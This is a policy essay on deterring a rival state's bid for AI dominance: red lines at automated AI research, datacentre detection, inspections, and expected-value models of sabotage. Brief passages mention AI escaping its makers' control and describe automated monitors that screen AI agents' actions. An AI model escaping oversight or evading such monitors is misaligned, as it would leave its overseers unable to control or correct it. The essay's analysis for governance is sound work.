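Hendrycks's candidate for the line is an intelligence recursion. In a social media post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He thought a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

This line fits the danger better than any of the earlier ones because it serves both the dominance trigger and the loss-of-control trigger. Few harmless projects would cross it. The important exception is the slow recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine at the end of their paper, under multilateral supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation. The line would have to exempt that, so in effect it would cover only recursions that rivals cannot supervise.

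The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had drawn a similar line in Beijing in March 2024. Their statement held that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule is broader than Hendrycks's example because a single system could violate it. It also requires people to help with the work, so approval alone would not satisfy it. But Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

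Clymer and colleagues tried to be more exact. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government, and it defines two thresholds:

- **AI agents automate most internal research and engineering.** A laboratory reaches this point when giving up AI agents in its software research would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.
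- **AI agents can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities.** This requires that agents could advance quickly, for instance within a year, to capabilities that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training, and with no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

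For the automation threshold, Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful staff find them. For the acceleration threshold, they mention controlled trials and the pace of algorithmic progress but propose no specific metric, because it is hard to tell whether rapid improvement will continue. The thresholds are meant for deciding when developers should have certain safeguards ready. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a government that used them to time an attack would be using them for a purpose they disclaimed.

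Abecassis objects mainly that a line at recursion falls too late. He writes that a state that responds when its rival deploys systems capable of recursion is reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The same models might be writing commercial software one day and designing their successors the next, and a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could follow soon after. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that if a line at recursion does leave too little time to respond, inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

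Abecassis is right that hardly any later point would be useful, because the next event after a recursion is the superintelligence that the threat was supposed to prevent. Whether a recursion is itself too late a line depends on how fast it runs. But the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja relies on inspections that do not yet exist. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state can't make a good threat about a line it can't see without the inspections. His preference for chips makes the most sense as an answer to this problem, because a state can watch for a chip factory without its rival's permission.

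### Where assistance ends and autonomy begins

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a recursion from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". This distinction was easy to draw in March 2025 but is much harder now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It grades its research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in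 August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, so the company already had Hendrycks's "fleet of thousands". It was still on the permitted side of his line only because he specified "fully automated".

A rival would have trouble relying on that distinction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built its index by drawing up about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was carried out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. This may be a sensible way to grade so many tasks, but a foreign government has none of those records and would hardly accept the developer's own AI as the judge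 of whether that AI is autonomous.

The last few percent of human work also matter more than their share suggests. Suppose people still have to do a fraction h of the research at the old speed, and AI does the rest almost instantly. The whole process can then go at most 1/h times faster. If people do a tenth of the work, the ceiling is tenfold, the speedup that would fit a decade into a year. If they do a hundredth, it is a hundredfold. A laboratory could therefore reach a dangerous pace without ever becoming fully autonomous, and could later raise its ceiling from tenfold to a hundredfold while its automated share rose only from 90% to 99%. (This is an upper bound, since experiments take time too.)

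Counting human approvals doesn't solve the problem either. An automated monitor at Anthropic, which checks agents' actions before they take effect, examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person. These systems screen for misbehaviour, so their figures don't measure how far people direct the research. But at such volumes, "explicit human approval" has to mean approving plans or whole projects rather than each step, and a company in a hurry could reduce that to a formality.

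The automation threshold that Clymer and colleagues defined depends on what would happen if the AI disappeared, and Anthropic may already have crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data in 2026. As thezvi reports, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. On the central estimate, removing the AI would reduce the company's pace by between a quarter and a half, which might well be more than losing half of the staff would slow it.

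A recursion requires a different test, which is whether research would continue at nearly the same pace without people. If it would, the research is autonomous, even if people still sign approvals. Anthropic had not reached that point. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A laboratory can thus rely heavily on AI that still depends on people. This seems a better test than counting tasks or approvals, though only insiders could apply it, and even they would have to estimate the answer.

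An outsider could look for the effects of autonomy instead. The scale Ho and colleagues built can reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. But thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

Another possible line is a date. In November 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research aimed at more capable ones, and that he wanted Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. It is simpler to ask whether a company has used a new model to help build its successor before a set date than whether its research is autonomous, and the question would come up earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects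 that nobody outside Anthropic can check that it waits, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is exempt. Kaplan's proposal to place external auditors inside the laboratories would help with both problems. Without auditors, a foreign government could not see the model or the date.

### Hardened and hidden datacentres

A state could treat a rival's fortification of its datacentres as the warning sign. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even rumours of fortified datacentres could make rivals fear a bid for dominance, and they recommend formal understandings not to build them. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

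Burying a datacentre would give rivals plenty of notice. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacentre, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The digging might therefore begin long before the training run it protects, although hardening is often discussed as a late sign of hostility. Concealment, by contrast, may leave a rival with nothing to observe.

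Hardening is weak evidence of aggression, for the reasons Mueller gives, and a state in a hurry might skip it. Using it as the line would also conflict with ordinary security. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to protect their software from theft by very well-resourced cyberattackers before AI can improve itself rapidly. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models better against theft. A rival might read either measure as preparation for a race.

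In a table of policy options, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a middle course in which developers secure their models against well-financed terrorist groups, but not against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A hardening line could sit between those two levels. But a developer would then have to leave its models open to theft by a hostile government to show that it meant no harm, and terrorists can still end up with the stolen models.

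### A decisive weapon

The last candidate is a weapon that would bring dominance, such as a near-perfect missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose waiting for one, since they expect states to act against the AI project first. But a government that shares Fearon's doubt that superintelligence will bring a strategic monopoly has some reason to ignore AI projects and watch for the weapons.

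This line would be the least likely to cause a false alarm, since few harmless projects involve intercepting an entire nuclear arsenal. Large physical systems would also give some warning, because the state has to test, manufacture and deploy them, but a cyberweapon might give none. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for weapons that nobody has yet imagined, which a rival would not know to look for. The line would not cover loss of control, because an AI could escape its makers before they had built any weapon.

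By this stage, sabotaging the AI project may also achieve little. Destroying the datacentre wouldn't destroy interceptors already in service, so the threatened state would have to attack the weapons themselves, which would be war in the ordinary sense.

### The price of acting early

| Candidate line | Proposed by | Bids that escape it | Harmless projects that cross it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
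| Chips or chip factories | Abecassis, for MIRI | Those that need few chips | Most commercial AI | Years, for a state starting from nothing |
| Training run above a limit | Scher and colleagues | Efficient training below the limit | Ordinary chatbots | Perhaps months |
| Dangerous capability in a test | Hendrycks and colleagues | Unreleased models | Models with commercial or medical uses | Uncertain; the model already exists |
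| Fully autonomous research | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fast research in which people keep a small part | A jointly supervised recursion | Disputed: days to years |
| Hardened or hidden datacentres | Hendrycks and Khoja, as evidence of intent | Unprotected projects | Protection against thieves | Years for burial, perhaps none for secrecy |
| Decisive weapon | Nobody, as a trigger for AI sabotage | Cyberweapons, loss of control | Few | Little or none |

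Events early in a bid for dominance are easier to see, but they also happen all the time in ordinary AI development. A line drawn at a later event would correspond more closely to the danger but leave little time to act. Hardening facilities by burying them is a partial exception because it is both visible and slow, but a state can make a bid without doing it.

The trade-off is hard to avoid because commercial AI and a bid for dominance use the same chips, and for a long time the same models and staff. A government can ease it by responding more mildly when the earlier lines are crossed. It might spy on large concentrations of chips, ask questions about the biggest training runs, and threaten sabotage only over a recursion it cannot supervise. False alarms would do less harm, because the lines that ordinary companies cross would bring scrutiny rather than sabotage. But the threat of sabotage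 would depend on the boundary between assisted and autonomous research, which lies inside a rival's laboratory and is hard to draw even for the people who work there.

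## Would a rival see the line being crossed in time?

A government that fears a rival's AI project needs to know that a facility exists, what its chips are doing, and what the resulting models can do. It can learn a good deal about the facility from satellites and sales records, without the rival's permission. It can learn much less about what the chips are doing, and almost nothing about an unreleased model. Unfortunately, it would need to know about both to tell whether the rival had crossed a line set at fully autonomous research.

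### What outsiders can see

Large datacentres are hard to hide, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that on the roofs of hospitals and hotels, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every larger datacentre in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller facilities.

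Electricity and sales records help too. A datacentre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large datacentres accounts for the location of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They can't rule out that a state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

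A state with methods as good as Anthropic's could train a model near the frontier on ten thousand chips, at a site that satellites might miss. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second, together they reach 10^26 operations in under eight months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. The state would need more chips to run thousands of copies of the model as researchers and to carry out their experiments, so recursion would be harder to hide than a training run.

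Rivals could find a datacentre without knowing what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that heat images can show that a datacentre is running, but that satellites probably can't distinguish AI datacentres from others. Rivals may not know who is using it either. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that these arrangements are sometimes secret. A datacentre that switched from serving customers to running automated researchers would probably look the same from orbit, so rivals could miss the start of a recursion even in a building they had been photographing for years.

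The model is even harder to assess from outside. Companies use their new systems internally first, so Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that substantial automation of research could happen without anyone outside noticing. Abecassis adds that the change may be too gradual to notice. He compares it to "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps so small that none seems to justify a response.

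### Arnold's observability argument

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these blind spots could make MAIM fail by causing either false alarms or missed bids. In his example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and begin sabotage, when China is in fact preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In his example of a missed bid, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

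Arnold mainly objects that governments may watch the wrong things. MAIM relies heavily on observing compute, chips and datacentres, but new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less on it than American companies spent on their frontier models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

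DeepSeek's R1 is decent evidence that counting chips can mislead, although it roughly matched an existing American model and was hardly a bid for dominance. More worryingly, officials found out about R1 because DeepSeek published it, and a state that feared sabotage would have strong reason to keep its model secret.

Arnold also doubts that intelligence services can watch so many places at once. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote, some of them at several sites, as were allied companies such as France's Mistral. The number of laboratories matters less if only a few have enough chips for a recursion. A more serious difficulty is that the two sides can't monitor each other equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security and an open society does less domestic counterintelligence. Chinese laboratories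 are harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models. If he is right, MAIM might restrain American projects more reliably than Chinese ones.

Spying can also make matters worse. A country that copies a rival laboratory's methods to judge its progress could use them to catch up, and the laboratory's government can't tell which the country intends. Each side would have a reason to lie, too. Arnold imagines China spreading false information to seem less advanced than it is. That would be a sensible precaution against sabotage, but it would make its rival less likely to trust reassuring evidence.

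His remaining argument is that if a breakthrough can arrive before anyone confirms it, a government with suggestive evidence must either wait for better evidence or attack on what it has. Each side knows the other faces the same choice, so each may want to attack first because it expects the other to, even if neither has started a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM at least offers ways to reduce the danger, including inspections and a ladder of milder responses.

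They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make governments less afraid of one another. But their reply does not show that a threat of sabotage works when the state making it can't see its target. A doctrine also affects how a government responds to an ambiguous report. If the United States and China had promised not to interfere with each other's AI, as Mazarr proposes, a mistaken report might lead to alarm and a larger research budget. Under MAIM, it could lead to an attack, depending on how much certainty leaders demanded.

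### Ambiguity and belief

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In her chapter of a volume with colleagues, she argues that states assume the worst when they can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares this "pre-AGI zone" to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The two countries could eventually count each other's missiles. Progress in AI is harder to observe because it consists largely of datasets, private code and work on private computers, and commercial developers make many of the important choices.

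Kreps concludes that moving quickly through the period of ambiguity might be safer than lingering in it, if governments can follow one another's progress. Most of her case depends on that condition. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training runs, but in 2026 the laboratories' strongest models are internal. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long. Faster development would shorten the ambiguity, but it would also give a rival less time to notice a bid.

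Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress precisely, and he warns of an attack on a rival's "real or imagined" advances. More evidence helps only if leaders interpret it correctly. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies were confident but wrong about Iraq's weapons programmes. Leaders can also dismiss an accurate warning because they doubt that the technology will matter much.

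Staying on the permitted side of a line protects a developer from attack only if its rival believes that it has done so. When the line concerns work inside a laboratory, the developer needs some way to prove its restraint.

### How fast might a recursion run?

Estimates of how long a recursion would take range from minutes to years, and some forecasters doubt that it would accelerate much. At the fast end, Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a fast takeoff as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis worries about a recursion lasting days to weeks, while their own estimate is months to years.

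The more detailed forecasts mostly support them. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI fully automating a leading laboratory's coding, and a 60% chance within three years. The group's simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalled until more computing power became available. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the chance of the fastest outcomes, because the earlier model had ignored the time it takes to train a new model with each improved algorithm.

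Davidson and Houlden estimated something slightly different in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. They therefore consider a whole year at ten times the normal pace possible, but don't expect it.

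Much depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than those ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this balance with a number r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time, and each later doubling is faster still. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the explosion dies away.

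Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks. But progress could be slower, because experiments need chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more.

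In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli is less confident that the process would sustain itself. Simulations of research with fixed computing and human labour produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. The rate at which AI systems become more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, the largest share. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave only an 18% chance of six years of progress happening in two, even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

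Even if a threatened government knew that a recursion had begun, it would struggle to estimate how long it had to respond, because the laboratories it is worried about hold the best data on efficiency at the frontier.

### Four steps against the clock

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that sabotage can keep the peace only if states can detect and answer a dangerous project before it breaks out. Somebody has to detect unusual activity, analysts have to work out what it means, leaders have to decide what to do, and the sabotage has to take effect. If these steps together take longer than the project needs to break out, the threat fails, however capable the saboteurs are.

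Suppose a rival government takes six weeks to detect the bid, four to assess it, one to decide and two to act. That is 13 weeks, or three months, which would be quick for something this unfamiliar. If the leader's research runs at ten times the normal speed throughout, it makes two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. If the leader began eight months ahead and the follower continued at the ordinary pace, the leader would finish about 35 months ahead. Every extra month spent checking the evidence would add another nine months to the gap.

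The example probably exaggerates the harm from delay at the beginning of a recursion. Chan and colleagues calculate that research reaches ten times its initial pace only after about 18 months, so losing three months at the start would do much less harm than losing three months later. A government that noticed early might have a year or more to act. But an early recursion would look very much like the heavily automated research that came before it. By the time the acceleration was obvious, each further week of checking would do much more harm.

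Governments can shorten some of the steps by preparing in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence and cyber agencies to prepare for disruption as part of their ordinary work, and leaders could agree beforehand on what would justify it. Assessment is harder to speed up because analysts need evidence from inside the project. If they rush, they can expect more false alarms.

### What inspection could add

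Inspectors could answer some questions that satellites can't. Koopmanschap and Barten describe monitoring a known datacentre with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient to prevent violations at monitored sites, though they acknowledge that some components still need work.

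The tools were at very different stages in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that people can inspect datacentres now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same review cites Brundage and colleagues' judgement that the strictest audits, which would look for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence continuously by recording the traffic between a datacentre and the outside world as raw evidence of what its chips did. It does not try to find undeclared computers.

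Some of this could start before any agreement between the United States and China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a test bed. Officials could inspect foreign datacentres by video, audit how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, and check whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its business. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable datacentre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's help. These proposals are useful, but a government that had to judge a rival's project in 2026 could not count on them.

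Hidden sites remain the weak point in detection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose searching the records of companies that supply datacentre equipment, inspecting suspicious buildings, and using cameras to check that new datacentres contain no secret rooms. They admit that an underwater facility, or one with very good operational security, would be hard to find with these methods. Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a handful of companies make the best chips, the memory they need and the machines that produce them. But tracking would not locate chips that had gone missing before it began.

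Even a perfect record of chip activity would not be enough to tell whether a recursion was under way. Inspectors would also need to know how much people were still directing the research and what the newest models could do. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. That would help the company's own government, but a rival would need its own access or a good reason to trust the evaluators. The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting is no substitute for outside verification.

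Vaynman and Volpe explain why governments may refuse such access. Civilian and military AI are so closely connected that foreign inspectors would have to look into economic and military secrets. A country might reasonably fear that the inspectors would learn the methods needed to make a bid for dominance.

### Using threats to obtain transparency

Abecassis's circularity objection remains. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out sabotage, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to win those inspections. He considers whether the state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that the threatened states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Any information they gave under such pressure would need very careful checking. This approach would also be a strange way to stabilise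 MAIM, since it would begin by threatening the projects that the policy should leave alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja give a better answer, arguing that deterrence can begin with each state's own espionage and later develop into a system of verification. If spies can already see enough to support a crude threat, deterrence can start before a verification system exists. A state could also threaten to respond whenever a rival refused inspection of a very large datacentre, because a refusal is easy to observe. That would penalise secrecy even when there was no bid for dominance behind it, and it would miss any datacentre the state didn't know about. Abecassis has therefore identified a serious but not insurmountable difficulty, and how serious it is depends mainly on how much the spies can see.

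This makes poor security valuable. Barnett and Scher point out that a regime based on sabotage largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to stop theft by non-state groups, yet vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. The intermediate security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would aim for this range. The range may be narrow, and it could disappear if AI makes criminals as capable as today's intelligence services. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. A laboratory that fixed this might also shut out foreign spies.

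Agreed access would give rivals a more dependable view of a project than weak security would. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let one another fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. Similarly, a laboratory could protect its models well and still admit inspectors. Sabotage would still be difficult, however, because admitting inspectors need not make a project easier to attack.

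States could also give themselves more time by making a breakout slower. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling datacentres, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But they warn that once AI systems can automate research, a breakout might be quick even with limited computing. States might then have to delete those systems too, and it would be very hard to prove to a rival that nobody had kept a copy.

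## Why is the will to strike not enough?

A threat to strike works only if the government making it is willing to act and can tell when to act. A government that cannot see inside its rival's laboratories might hope that being frightened enough to attack on thin evidence will make up for this, since its rival would presumably keep well away from anything that resembles a bid for dominance. But a government that can't tell when to act may attack often and still deter very little.

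### Seven conditions

Drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Others believe that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival stands to gain.
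7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The first three conditions are about the red line, and only the fifth is about will. A state can meet the conditions for one without the other. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so it might set an excellent red line for American AI that nobody in Washington believed. Conversely, Chinese leaders might be ready to risk war to stop an American superintelligence while their analysts disagreed about whether anyone was building one.

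Abecassis uses Taiwan to illustrate his framework. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for the island, but everyone would recognise a Chinese invasion, so the doubt is about American will. With AI, a government could remove all doubt about its will to strike and still leave its rival unsure which actions it would treat as an aggressive bid for dominance.

RAND's crisis exercise *Infinite Potential* suggests that a state's response depends heavily on how it identifies the threat. Participants had to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An exercise is limited evidence, but an attack that had already happened should have been easier to identify than a bid for dominance.

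### What a nuclear attack settles

Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven features. The red line is clear, an attack is visible, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive the attack, and its retaliation gets through. The weapons are unlikely to escape their owners' control. Finally, both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three features.

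Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge a preventive regime by the standards of retaliation. That answers the objections about attribution and about the need for forces that survive a first strike. The risk of losing control of an AI gives a state another reason to act. But a clear line, and the ability to see when a rival crosses it, matter more to a state that acts first than to a nuclear power waiting to retaliate, because there has been no attack to show that the rival has acted.

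*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why nuclear powers can also wait rather than strike first. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the destruction that follows if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. Attacking is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I. If D is 100, I is 1 and the strike has a one in ten chance of working, V must exceed 910. If the chance is one in a hundred, V must exceed 10,000. A secure enemy arsenal keeps π low, which makes a first strike unattractive, and a state can survive without launching one.

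A race to AGI is different in the model. If the leader succeeds and controls its AI, the other state ends up with almost nothing, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence is durable is a good reason to doubt the first assumption when the other state has nuclear weapons. But a government that accepts both assumptions can't safely wait to resolve its doubts before deciding.

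### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how such a government might decide. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic.

Let p be the probability that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance, and L the loss the government would suffer if a bid succeeded. A strike costs C whether or not the suspicion is correct, and it stops a real bid with probability s. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it strikes, it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − s)L. Striking is therefore better when

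p > C/(sL).

Suppose C is 10, s is 0.5 and L is 100. The government should then strike if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is a bid.

Now suppose that 5% of the projects the government worries about are bids. Its intelligence services raise an alarm about 80% of the bids and 10% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are bids and 950 are not, so the services raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The probability that a project is a bid, given an alarm, is 40/135, or about 30%. This is above the threshold for striking, so a willing government strikes, and about 70% of its strikes hit projects that are not bids.

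The government's reasoning is sound, given how much it fears a successful bid. A stronger will to strike wouldn't make it right more often, because that only lowers the threshold for striking, and the same 95 alarms would still be false. Better evidence would help a great deal. If the services raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless projects instead of 10%, about nine strikes in ten would hit a real bid.

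If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%. The government would then strike without any alarm, because its initial 5% chance that such a project is a bid is already above the threshold. Good monitoring could still prevent a strike, because a project that the government's services had examined without raising an alarm would have only a 1.2% chance of being a bid. If L is 2,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and the government would strike even after such an examination.

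The size of L is therefore crucial, and it is also what participants in this debate disagree about most. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rival's superintelligence as a threat to a state's survival, which implies a very large L. Fearon instead concludes from his analysis of nuclear weapons that governments have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will get AGI first. If L were only 20 in the example, the threshold would be 100% and no amount of evidence would justify a strike.

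The other two numbers are also open to dispute. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state, which means a low s. Developers can restore a corrupted model from its last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. He also reports that he has yet to see a tabletop exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development altogether. If s were 0.1 and L were 100, the threshold would again be 100%. (A strike that only delays a bid may still be worth something, particularly if the delay lets the other side catch up.)

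Wildeford and Delaney give a reason to think that C is high. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering cyber sabotage would have to account for some chance of nuclear war, and they might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

The calculation leaves out milder responses, which would often be better than a strike at odds of 30%. It also treats the decision as now or never, although a government could spend more time gathering evidence. Waiting carries a risk if the rival's research is accelerating, but a government that ignored these options would strike too readily.

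### Why the rival might not stop

The calculation so far leaves out what the rival gains by holding back. We need to know that to tell whether the threat deters anyone.

Let G be the rival's expected gain from making a bid, after allowing for the chance that sabotage stops it. Let d be the probability that it suffers a strike if it bids, f the probability that it suffers one if it doesn't, and K the cost of a strike. Bidding is worth G − dK. Holding back is worth −fK, since an innocent state may suffer a strike too. Restraint therefore pays only if

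G < (d − f)K.

Deterrence depends on how much a bid for AI dominance increases the chance of a strike. If a state expects its rival to attack either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back, however terrible the attack would be.

The threatened government's evidence and its threshold determine both d and f. In the earlier example, it strikes after every alarm, so d is 80% and f is 10%. The table shows what happens as the government's fear of a successful bid grows while C and s stay the same.

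| Loss feared (L) | When it strikes | Chance of a strike on a bidder (d) | Chance of a strike on a non-bidder (f) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Never | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | After an alarm | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 1,000, without monitoring | On general suspicion | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2,000 | Even without an alarm from its monitoring | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The most frightened government in the table deters no better than the one that never strikes. A government needs some will to strike, because without it d and f are both zero. But once it acts on every alarm, more will can only raise the chance that it attacks a state that has done nothing. With this evidence, no amount of will can raise the difference between d and f above 70 points.

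(Sabotage that nearly always worked would also discourage bids, by reducing G.)

Schelling made the same point without the algebra in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If someone points a gun at you and tells you not to take another step, you have a reason to stop only if you believe you won't be shot for standing still, so the threat has to come with an assurance. In the inequality, the threat is credible if d is high, and the assurance is credible if f is low.

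An assurance about AI is hard to give because the government promising not to strike must be able to recognise restraint. If an American laboratory called off an intelligence recursion and Chinese intelligence couldn't tell, the laboratory would be no safer from attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that rivals watching each other for an ill-defined moment of danger could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

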